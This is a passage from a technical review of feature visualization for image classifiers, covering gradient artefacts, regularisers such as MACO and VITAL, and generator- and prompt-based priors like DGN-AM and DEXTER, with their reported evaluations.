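Their theory could also explain why unrealistic results recur across architectures. They trained five architectures on images altered using a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Networks that learn from similar data seem to pick up similar non-robust features, so the common cause may be the data rather than the act of maximising.

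The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes an experiment that further supports this. The experiment kept only the part of each image that lies along the main directions of adversarial changes, and accuracy barely fell.

But not every adversarial change uses a feature of the data. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled images, though it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. The results from these images also may not extend to visualisations, because Ilyas and colleagues changed photographs only slightly, while a visualisation usually starts from noise and changes far more. A direct test would train a new network on unregularised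 visualisations and see whether it can classify photographs. If it can, smoothing the visualisations removes real features of the data, and producing a picture that is both readable and complete would require changing the network, for example by adversarial training.

### Fine patterns in the gradient

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise to layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network. These include strided convolutions, which Dai and colleagues blamed for the fine patterns in their robot controllers' images, and pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with one number.

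Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain how these layers create patterns in the gradient. Computing the gradient means going backwards through the layers and spreading each output's share over the pixels its filter covered. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel along a row lies under two filter positions and the rest lie under one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels lie under four positions and others under one. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the image's content. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so it sends that window's whole gradient to one pixel. Odena and colleagues believe that this causes the less regular fine patterns.

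In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in gradients computed on ordinary photographs. In a ResNet50, the share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so the trend doesn't depend on training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, reduced the fine detail.

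They also checked how much information the fine detail carries, by using gradients to predict the effect of slight changes to the image. Predictions from a gradient without its high frequencies were nearly as accurate as those from the full gradient, and better than those from zero, shuffled or random gradients. This suggests that a regulariser can discard the fine detail and lose little information. However, they tested only small changes around a photograph, not a search that follows the fine pattern for a thousand steps.

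In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) interpret the fine detail as a sign that the network relies on high frequencies. They trained networks that differed only in the smoothness of the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On average, the gradients contained more fine detail when the ReLU's corner at zero was sharper, for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette. An explanation that smooths the gradient afterwards describes a smoother function than the one the network computes, and Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this difference as an "explanation gap".

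The disagreement is partly about what counts as an artefact. The checkerboard reflects a real sensitivity of the network, not a calculation error. A pixel covered by four filter positions influences the output by four routes, and an image with a matching checkerboard can excite the unit more. This sensitivity comes from the layout of the layers and not from the data, so someone who wants to know what the network learned loses little by hiding it. But non-robust features can also consist of fine detail, and a filter that removes the checkerboard removes them too.

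The search does make matters worse, because it follows slope instead of height. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies the rapid variations in a function. For example, the ripple $0.1 \sin(100x)$ is a tenth as high as the broad wave $\sin x$, but its maximum slope is ten times as large. A search on their sum climbs the nearest ripple and stops there, which may be far from the top of the wave.

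The same paper proves that averaging over random perturbations dampens rapid variations, which suggests why randomly shifting the image helps. Odena and colleagues found that applying the network at a different offset in each step cancelled some of the checkerboard pattern. The cause can also be treated inside the network by filtering out high frequencies before each downsampling step. Zhang (2019) did this in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, and accuracy on ImageNet rose.

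### Searches that get stuck

In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz attribute more of the failure to poor optimisation. They show that gradient ascent can fail even on functions whose maximum is obvious. For example, suppose pixel values range from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and the activation is the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ over all pixels. A plain white image maximises the activation. But if the search starts from noise, pixels below zero have no gradient and never change, so part of the noise stays in the final image.

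A Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Every pixel then moves, but the negative ones move more slowly, so some patterns develop long before others. Local maxima are a further problem. With a slope of 0.1, take the activation to be the sum over all pixels of

$$\mathrm{LReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{LReLU}(-0.2\,x_i).$$

A white pixel contributes 0.98, a mid-grey one 0 and a black one 0.1. A dark pixel would have to pass through grey to become white, so the search turns it black instead. From random noise, about half the pixels end up black and half white. The result looks like static, although a plain white image would score highest.

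The proposed remedy, ProxyGrad, computes the activation with the original ReLUs but uses a positive slope for negative inputs when it computes the gradient. Linse and colleagues tested it on the class outputs of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. After 500 steps without a regulariser, the mean activation was about 330 with ProxyGrad and 300 with the ordinary gradient. With weak blurring and small rotations, the means were 130 and 100. Using Leaky ReLUs for both the activation and the gradient tended to give lower activations than the original network. Linse and colleagues also judged by eye that ProxyGrad's images were cleaner, with more distinct shapes.

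The altered gradient can also introduce errors. At a slope of 0.3, far above the best range, the image for "poncho" filled with something like animal faces. The researchers suspect that a part of the network specialising in faces dominated the optimisation.

These experiments show that ordinary gradient ascent misses higher maxima, but not that this is why unregularised images are noisy. If the noise came mainly from searches stopping at low maxima, natural-looking images should score higher than noisy ones, but here the regularised images scored less than half as high as the unregularised ones. Better optimisation should still help where a search is stuck, as it did for the language-model prompts that needed several words to change together.

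### Units that respond to several things

Some images fail because they are jumbled rather than noisy. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to units that respond to several kinds of image, which they call facets. A "grocery store" output, for example, has to respond both to rows of produce and to the front of a shop. A search that starts from random noise isn't steered towards either facet, so different parts of the image may develop towards different facets, with clashing colours and scales.

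Their remedy is to choose the starting image. They record the activations that each of a category's roughly 1,300 training images produces in a late layer. They group the images into ten clusters by these activations, average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start one search from each average. For "bell pepper" this gave separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones and green ones on the plant. For "movie theater" it gave both the seats inside and the front of the building. Only units from the third layer on had clearly distinct facets.

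Another test counts against blending as a general explanation. Nguyen and colleagues started searches from mixtures of two training images from different clusters, and the result usually resembled one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. Searches that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers even produced whole peppers. Blending may therefore depend on starting from noise, where nothing favours one facet across the whole image.

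Some units may also respond to a real mixture of things. Maximising one unit in a late hidden layer produced what looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The unit may detect "something underwater", or the clusters may have been too coarse to separate its facets. Two other methods did not settle the question.

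How a unit combines its facets determines whether a jumbled image is wrong. Suppose an image of produce and an image of a shopfront each give an activation of 5. If the unit adds its facets, an image with both reaches 10, and the jumble is the correct maximum even if no photograph looks like it. If the unit takes the larger of the two, including the second facet doesn't raise the activation, and the jumble is an artefact of the search. Separate starting points prevent that artefact. For a unit that adds its facets, they produce more readable pictures but hide that the combination activates it more. Choosing a different unit, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, may then help more than changing the search.

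### Causes in the search and causes in the network

A perfect optimiser, one that always found the highest activation, would not leave a pixel black just because turning it white would first lower the activation. It would not stop at a minor local maximum, and it would not need to mix facets when one was enough. These failures come from the search, and a regulariser can remove them by steering the search past poor local maxima.

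The same optimiser would still add up thousands of tiny changes and exploit non-robust features. It would match the checkerboard if that raised the activation, and if a unit adds its facets together, it would combine them in one image. It would do all this more thoroughly than gradient ascent and still return an extreme image rather than a typical one. These causes lie in the network, and a regulariser can only hide them. The unregularised ResNet18 images produce higher activations, which suggests that much of the noise comes from these causes.

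A researcher can check what a regulariser has done by removing it and restarting the search from the finished image. If the image stays roughly the same, the regulariser had guided the search to a real maximum of the network's activation. If the activation climbs and the noise returns, the regulariser had been keeping patterns that the network responds to out of the image.

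## Penalties and transformations designed by hand

The earliest regularisers were based on general knowledge of photographs. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and moving an object a few pixels doesn't change what it is. Researchers turned such facts into short formulas that remove particular artefacts from the search. Each formula also biases the search towards image features that the unit may not respond to. Two newer methods, MACO and VITAL, use measurements of real images instead.

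### Decay, smoothing and clipping

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues alternate two operations. They take a step up the gradient, then apply a function $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

$$x \leftarrow r\big(x + \eta \nabla_x s(x)\big).$$

The simplest choice is L2 decay, $r(x) = (1-\theta)x$, which shrinks every pixel value by the same fraction and so keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. Nguyen and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that images follow a bell-shaped distribution around the average image. For a unit that sums the pixels with weights $w$, the search settles at $x = \eta w (1-\theta)/\theta$. Decay therefore limits the picture's contrast without changing its pattern, so weights that look like static still produce a picture that looks like static.

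Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours, does change the pattern. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and a blur multiplies wave $k$ by a factor $b_k$ that is near 1 for coarse waves and near 0 for fine ones. If the unit gives that wave the weight $w_k$, the search settles at a strength of

$$\eta\, w_k \frac{b_k}{1-b_k}.$$

A coarse wave with $b_k = 0.9$ ends up 81 times as strong as a fine wave with $b_k = 0.1$, even if the unit responds equally to both. Blurring therefore removes the static along with the evidence of how much the unit depends on fine detail. *Feature Visualization* notes that blurring also weakens real edges. A bilateral filter preserves them better because it mostly averages neighbours of similar colour.

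Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative reason why the fine waves need to be suppressed. In the first layer of their network, the five coarsest edge filters had an average activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, while the five finest averaged 5.4. Later layers may compensate by giving the fine filters larger weights, which would enlarge the fine part of the gradient. If so, blurring partly restores the proportions of coarse and fine waves found in photographs.

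Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. A common form is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|.$$

In a block of 16 by 16 pixels, a single vertical edge with a contrast of 1 has a total variation of 16, while a checkerboard of the same contrast has 480. The penalty therefore suppresses static and leaves a few clean outlines, but it also suppresses textures like fur or gravel much as it does noise. For *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues took 100 steps to reduce total variation for every step to raise the activation, and got fairly good images with no other regulariser.

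Even a smooth image has some pattern everywhere, because almost every pixel can add a little to the activation. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried setting pixels to zero if they had small values or small estimated contributions to the activation. This leaves the main object on an empty background, but it can also delete context that the network uses, such as the blue water in the evolved "starfish" images.

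### Random transformations

Another approach leaves the image alone and changes what the search maximises. It asks for a high activation on average over a set $\mathcal{T}$ of small transformations:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[s(\tau(x))\big].$$

At every step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

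These transformations remove patterns that excite a unit only at exact pixel positions. Suppose a unit's weights form vertical stripes one pixel wide. An image with matching stripes excites it, but a shift of one pixel reverses the effect. Averaged over all horizontal shifts from −16 to 16 pixels, only 3% of the gain remains, compared with 62% for a smooth wave that repeats every 64 pixels. However, the picture no longer shows whether the unit is sensitive to exact position, size or angle.

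How much these shifts help depends on the other regularisers in use. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports that they make results sharper and more vivid, but Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement when they added them to total variation. Shifts and total variation both suppress fine patterns, so adding one may do little when the other is already strong.

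The 2015 paper also gives a general reason for using such tools. It describes classifiers as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they learned from, so a maximum found there is weak evidence of how they process photographs. That is a good argument for staying near natural images, but it doesn't justify removing every fine pattern, because non-robust features occur in natural images too.

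### Searching in a Fourier basis

Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts an image into a list $z$ of the waves that compose it, and its inverse converts the list back. The search adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels, with a scale $a_k$ for each wave:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(a \odot z),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. They chose the scales so that all frequencies have equal energy in $z$, and they separated the colour channels in a similar way. In photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones, so their scales are larger.

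The scales affect how fast the search builds up each wave. The gradient for $z_k$ contains the factor $a_k$, and converting the change back to pixels multiplies it by $a_k$ again, so wave $k$ grows at a rate proportional to $a_k^2$. If the scale is inversely proportional to frequency and one wave is 100 times finer than another, plain gradient ascent builds up the finer wave 10,000 times more slowly.

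The new coordinates leave every image available and its activation unchanged, so a search that always found the highest point would end in the same place. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it to different local maxima. The activation kept rising as they multiplied the number of steps, which suggests their runs stopped well before a maximum. However, the new coordinates reduced fine patterns even with every other regulariser switched off. Under either explanation, the picture depends partly on when the researcher stops the search.

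### MACO

The Fourier method worked on GoogLeNet but does badly on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that it fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations they add. They used the method to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, then compared the average strength of each wave in the visualisations with its average strength in photographs. The visualisations had far more energy in the fine waves, which did not happen with the older networks LeNet and VGG. The method makes fine waves grow more slowly, but they still build up if strengthening them keeps raising the activation.

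MACO, the method they propose, rules this out. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

1. Compute the magnitude of every wave in a large set of natural images and take the averages. This gives a list $r$ that serves for every unit.
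2. Choose starting phases $\varphi$ and build the image $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
3. Add a little random noise, cut out a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average, enlarge it and pass it through the network.
4. Compute how the activation would change with each phase, and adjust the phases to raise it. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 256 times in all.
5. Average the pixel gradients over the whole run and use them as a transparency mask, which fades the areas that the search hardly worked on.

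This method has no penalty weight $\lambda$ to set, and it needs only two kinds of transformation, compared with ten or more for the Fourier method. But before masking, each wave has the same strength in every unit's image. Regular stripes concentrate their energy in a few waves, so the method cannot produce an image full of stripes for a unit that responds to one.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on 500 class outputs from each of three networks, the transformers ViT and FlexiViT and the convolutional network ResNetV2. They showed the images to six other classifiers, which assigned MACO's images to the intended class 48% to 97% of the time and the Fourier images 20% to 64% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. MACO did better in all 18 pairings. Its images were also closer to photographs by FID, a measure of the distance between two collections of images as a separate network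 represents them. The gain was modest, with MACO scoring 231 against 250 for the Fourier images on FlexiViT, and 313 against 318 on ResNetV2.

They left out methods with learned priors because those would inevitably score better on closeness to photographs. This is fair to MACO, but MACO has a similar advantage on this score because it takes its magnitudes from photographs.

Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's parts one by one on FlexiViT. The complete method reached a class score of 5.1 and an FID of 211. Without the mask, crops and noise, leaving only the fixed magnitudes, the score rose to 11.7 but the FID worsened to 325. The Fourier method without its transformations scored 12.4 with an FID of 313. So the fixed magnitudes alone did not bring the images closer to photographs as measured by FID, and the improvement came from combining them with crops and noise. Fel and colleagues conclude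 that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the score.

They also tested whether the images help people predict the network's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would excite a class output more. The analysis included 174 people, each of whom had seen MACO images, Fourier images or no images. Compared with no images, MACO without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.5, and MACO with the mask doubled them. The Fourier images gave no significant improvement. Predictions were hardest for the vision transformer.

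This is better evidence than a score for realism, because people had to predict what the network would do. But all the units were class outputs such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so an image could help just by revealing the name of the class. No group saw real photographs that excite the unit, so the study cannot show whether MACO improves on dataset examples.

### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose internal activations are distributed like those of real images, instead of one that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

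For a class output, they pick 50 random photographs of the class. In each chosen layer, a channel produces one activation per position, $D$ values in total. VITAL sorts these values from smallest to largest for every photograph and averages them rank by rank, which gives a target list $t_1, \dots, t_D$. It sorts the visualisation's values in the same way, into $z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(D)}$, and changes the image to reduce

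$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(z_{(k)} - t_k\big)^2,$$

summed over channels and layers. Small penalties on total variation and pixel size remain. This discourages repetition directly. An image with five dogs would make a dog-detecting channel active at far more positions than a typical photograph does, and the lists would no longer match.

For a unit inside the network, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most. These patches may share features irrelevant to the unit, such as grass behind many birds when the unit responds to beaks. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that works backwards from the unit and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it.

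Görgün and colleagues tested the images on five networks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that the visualised network assigns to the intended class. The second is the percentage that CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, assigns to that class. The last column gives CLIP's percentage for real photographs.

| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs (CLIP) |
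|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 / 6.7 | 29.4 / 12.9 | 99.9 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 9.3 | 99.9 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1 / 2.8 | 66.1 / 7.2 | 100.0 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 1.7 | 44.3 / 3.9 | 99.8 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 10.3 | 24.9 / 17.5 | 89.6 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

The CLIP figures are more informative than the ResNet50 figures. ResNet50 computes its class scores from the average of each channel in its last block over all positions. An image that matches the photographs' activations in that block has nearly the same averages, so ResNet50 is almost certain to classify it correctly. CLIP took no part in making the images, yet it recognised them nearly as often as it recognised photographs.

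In a first study, 58 people rated from 1 to 5 how well class images fitted a given word and how well images of inner units matched the real patches that excite those units. VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. Participants also described images in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', and its weakest images scored nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

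A second study, with 42 people, used the task of choosing between partly covered photographs.

| Images shown | Correct, class outputs | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

VITAL had the best results again, but the study covered only four class outputs and nine inner units, and it reports no results for a control group that saw no images. Such a group matters because the task can be easy even without images. In a pilot study by Fel and colleagues, participants who saw no images were right 83% of the time until the researchers changed where the squares went. The rating method for inner units also favours VITAL, since participants compared its images with highly activating patches, which VITAL builds its images to match.

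Another test compared how strongly 90 inner units of ResNet50 respond to synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activate them most. In random pairs of one synthetic image and one photograph, the synthetic image activated the unit more in 31% of cases for the Fourier method, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. The Fourier method and MACO try to maximise the activation, but their images usually activated the units less than the photographs did, so these regularised searches were not finding maxima in this test. VITAL, which has a different goal, did better.

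VITAL also has failures. Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the loss doesn't require the parts of an object to be in the right places. Görgün and colleagues show images of a Persian cat and a husky with unrealistic structure, and on ViT-L-32 the scorpion and the water snake are hard to make out.

### The case for better constraints

Defenders of regularisation can point out that better constraints have fixed failures that looked inherent to the method. Yosinski and colleagues suggested in 2015 that images had looked unrealistic only because earlier priors "may simply have been too weak". With their own priors, they could guess the class from a set of images in nearly every case. They also saw beetles with coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, which blurring alone could not have produced. The Fourier method gave readable images for every channel of GoogLeNet but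 did poorly on deeper networks, where MACO did better. VITAL then gave recognisable images on networks where MACO had produced mostly repetitive patterns.

The evidence about maximisation itself is less clear. Under the limit set earlier, a method counts as regularisation only if it still seeks a maximum, so MACO qualifies but VITAL does not. VITAL's success resembles the result with tissue slides, where pathologists agreed more on images that reproduced averaged activations than on maximised ones. Both results suggest that images are easier to read when the method does not maximise activation.

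VITAL's class images also depend closely on the reference photographs. The standard version for class outputs uses no relevance weights and does not maximise the class score, so its calculation does not use the weights of the class output. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, the network still assigned 99.9% of the images to the right class, but the share that CLIP classified correctly fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The choice of photographs partly determines what people recognise in such an image.

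### One unit, several pictures

The main objection to hand-designed regularisers is that their settings change the image, and researchers choose those settings by looking at the images. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of decay, blur and clipping and kept four that gave recognisable images in different styles. They used all four to visualise the "gorilla" output of one network. With strong decay, no blur and clipping that removed the weakest 20% of pixels, the images consist of fine, high-frequency patterns. With almost no decay, a blur every four steps and no clipping, they show broad, smooth forms. A viewer might conclude from the first set that the unit depends on texture and from the second that it depends on shape, although both sets show the same unit in the same network. Yosinski and colleagues thought the smooth version was the best single choice, but recommended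 looking at all four together.

VITAL gives a similar example for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Without relevance weights, the image shows a whole mushroom. With them, it shows mainly the cap and the colour associated with its spores. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the network uses. If the relevance weights are right, the image of the whole mushroom is easier to interpret but less faithful to the network.

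Nguyen and colleagues also warn that networks of different depths often need different settings, which makes it hard to compare what the networks have learned. MACO improved on this by using the same settings for all three networks in its main comparison, but VITAL again needed adjustment. For class images, the last block's weight in VITAL's loss is 100 for DenseNet121, 1 for ResNet50 and 0.1 for ViT-L-32. Image size matters too. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on ResNet50 with images 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224, the share that the network classified correctly fell from 29.4% to 2.1%, although the researchers found the larger images easier to read.

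Offert complains that regularisation interprets the network before the viewer does, and the complaint fits these cases well. But a search without a regulariser is not neutral either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it in effect treats every possible image as equally likely, which is a poor assumption. Any search that ends also favours some images over others, whether or not the researcher chose that preference, because it visits only a tiny fraction of all images and its route depends on how distance is measured. Olah and colleagues show three directions from the same starting point, each of which is the steepest under a different measure of distance.

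This reply justifies using a prior, but it doesn't show which details of a picture come from the unit. One way to find out is to visualise the same unit with different regularisers. Details that appear under all three of decay, blur and fixed magnitudes are more likely to come from the unit than details that appear under only one of them.

A regulariser that frees a stuck search should also raise the activation. On FlexiViT, MACO's images had a higher class score than the Fourier method's (5.1 against 3.2) and were closer to photographs, as a defender of activation maximisation would hope. But the two methods used different transformations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of MACO's fixed magnitudes.

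The most convincing test would use the picture to predict something about photographs that the regulariser could not have supplied. Suppose one regulariser setting produces a picture of the gorilla unit that suggests texture, and another produces one that suggests shape. A researcher can remove the fine texture from some gorilla photographs, distort the outlines in others, and measure how much each change lowers the class score. The setting whose picture predicted the larger drop would be more faithful for that unit, even if its picture looked worse. Scores for realism cannot replace this test. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture, such as one of a spurious feature the network has learned, may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images and would then score worse on their measures.

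## Learned priors and sampling instead of maximising

Since 2016, researchers have used generative models trained on photographs as learned priors. Unlike a smoothness penalty, which only makes neighbouring pixels similar, these models hold information about how the parts of a pepper or a face fit together. The pictures became much more realistic, but because a second network now helps to make them, it is harder to tell what they reveal about the network being studied. Some researchers have gone further and, instead of maximising, sample many plausible images that excite the unit.

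### Searching in a generator's latent space

*Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks* introduced DGN-AM in 2016. According to a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the method's encoder $E$ is the first part of CaffeNet, up to a layer with 4,096 activations. Its generator $G$ is trained to reverse the encoder, so that $G(E(x)) \approx x$ for real photographs, and to produce images that a third network misclassifies as real.

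To visualise a unit, researchers keep all the networks fixed and search for the best code $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla_h s(G(h_t)) - \epsilon_2 \nabla_h R(h_t).$$

The gradient passes back from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. $R$ is a small penalty on the squared size of the code. DGN-AM also clips the code to keep it within a realistic range.

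A pixel search changes each pixel separately, so the easiest way to raise the activation is to scatter more fragments across the image, such as patches of shiny green pepper skin. Changing the code alters many pixels together, which makes a single coherent pepper easier to reach.

A generator trained on ImageNet photographs also produced recognisable pictures for networks that classify scenes or human activities. When the researchers synthesised whole videos for an activity classifier, the frames had no temporal order, which suggested that frame order had little effect on the classifier's output. They then shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the classifier's top labels stayed much the same.

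DGN-AM's pictures of a unit vary little and resemble the nine validation photographs that activate the unit most. Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), a successor by much of the same team, produced more varied pictures. It learns a prior for the code with a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from codes and so gives the direction toward more probable ones. It also adds random noise at every step, so it applies the three-part update rule given earlier for images to codes instead. DGN-AM is the case of this rule without noise.

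PPGN also maximises the logarithm of the class probability instead of the raw class score. Raising the score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, and the picture may then miss what is specific to a hartebeest. If $a_j$ is the raw score of class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability, the gradient of $\log p_i$ is

$$\nabla a_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla a_j,$$

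and the second term pushes down the scores of rival classes. Earlier researchers had got poor pictures by maximising the probability itself. Its gradient is the same expression multiplied by $p_i$, which is close to zero when the search starts from noise. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this, and not the influence of the rival classes, caused the poor results.

### Searching over prompts

Newer methods use text-to-image diffusion models as the prior and search for a prompt instead of a code. If $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of images that the model generates from prompt $c$, the search looks for

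$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c)}[s(x)],$$

the prompt whose images excite the unit most on average. DiffExplainer adjusts a few vectors that stand where words would normally go, and these vectors need not correspond to any real words. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words, so that a person can read the resulting prompt. Their method works as follows.

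1. It starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___".
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, chooses a word for each gap. A vector of 768 numbers placed before the sentence influences the choice, and the search adjusts only this vector.
3. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence.
4. The image goes through the classifier, and the gradient of the activation passes back through the whole chain to the vector.
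5. Because this gradient is weak, the method also records which words have given the best results on average and trains the vector to favour them.

The last step raised the share of generated images that the classifier assigned to the target class from 12% to 75%.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared their images with those from earlier methods on two quality scores based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP-IQA is the probability that an image fits "Good photo" better than "Bad photo". The second score, a semantic version of CLIP-IQA, adds the class name to both phrases.

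| Method | CLIP-IQA | Semantic CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Decay, blur and clipping (Yosinski and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Natural pre-images (2015) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| DGN-AM | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 | 0.96 |

These scores measure realism, not faithfulness to the network under study. Calculating them doesn't involve that network, so a good photograph of a pepper would score well whatever the network had learned about peppers. The scores may not measure realism reliably either. The natural pre-image method, which uses hand-designed regularisers, beat DGN-AM on both scores, but Nguyen and colleagues compared several methods, including these two, and judged DGN-AM's images the most natural.

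A user study came closer to measuring faithfulness. Its 100 participants compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs on which heat maps marked the regions relevant to a feature of the network. They more often found DEXTER's images similar in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's similar in shape, colour or texture. They also answered "no similarity" less often for DEXTER's images.

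### The prior or the network?

The main objection to learned priors is that the picture doesn't show whether a detail came from the prior or from the network under study. If a visualisation of a "bell pepper" output shows a stalk, the network may respond to stalks, or the generator may add a stalk to every pepper. Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and also warn that a prior may favour one network over another. DGN-AM may favour CaffeNet in this way, because its generator learned to reconstruct images from CaffeNet's activations.

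They reply that the DGN-AM generator can produce a wide range of images, including blurry ones, cut-up ones and ones with the colour channels in the wrong order. The results from the network trained on wrongly coloured photographs support this. The generator had learned from photographs with normal colours, yet the visualisations had false colours, so the false colours must have come from the network.

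But the reply concerns what the generator can produce, and the objection also concerns what it does produce when a feature has no effect on the unit's activation. A generator that can draw a pepper without a stalk may still include the stalk nearly every time, because most photographs of peppers do. If the stalk neither raises nor lowers the activation, maximising the activation gives no pressure to remove it. The generator's range is also limited. CaffeNet did classify static as a bell pepper, and a generator that cannot produce such static will never reveal this fact about the network.

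Some of DEXTER's results help to separate what Stable Diffusion contributes from what the search adds. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the right class. For 15 of the classes, the network's most important features belong to the object itself. A prompt with only the class name succeeded 86.4% of the time for these, and DEXTER's optimised prompt 87.9%, so the search added little to what Stable Diffusion already supplied. For the other 15 classes, the network relies on things that merely accompany the object. The optimised prompt raised the success rate for these from 43.1% to 63.0%, which suggests that the search had found something specific to the network, although results varied widely between classes.

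The clearest evidence comes from a classifier that separates water birds from land birds. Its training images were designed so that most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the land-bird class, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the water-bird class. These words name backgrounds rather than birds, which matches the correlation in the training data, so they probably did not come from the prior.

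Another test, meant to rule out bias from the prior, shows less. Carnemolla and colleagues gave the search a misleading first word, for example "lion" when the target was "tiger". The success rate was 76.8%, about the same as without the misleading word, so the search can recover from a bad start. But both conditions used Stable Diffusion to generate the images, so the test cannot show which details of a tiger come from the generator.

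They also added visual cues from DEXTER's written report on each class to a plain prompt, and the average success rate rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. For "puck", it rose from 0% to 79% when the prompt mentioned ice hockey play and player confrontations. Perhaps the network recognises pucks by the players around them. But the extra words also change what Stable Diffusion draws, and without them it may have drawn the puck badly or not at all. This again makes it hard to separate the effect of the prior from that of the network.

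### The most probable image is not a typical one

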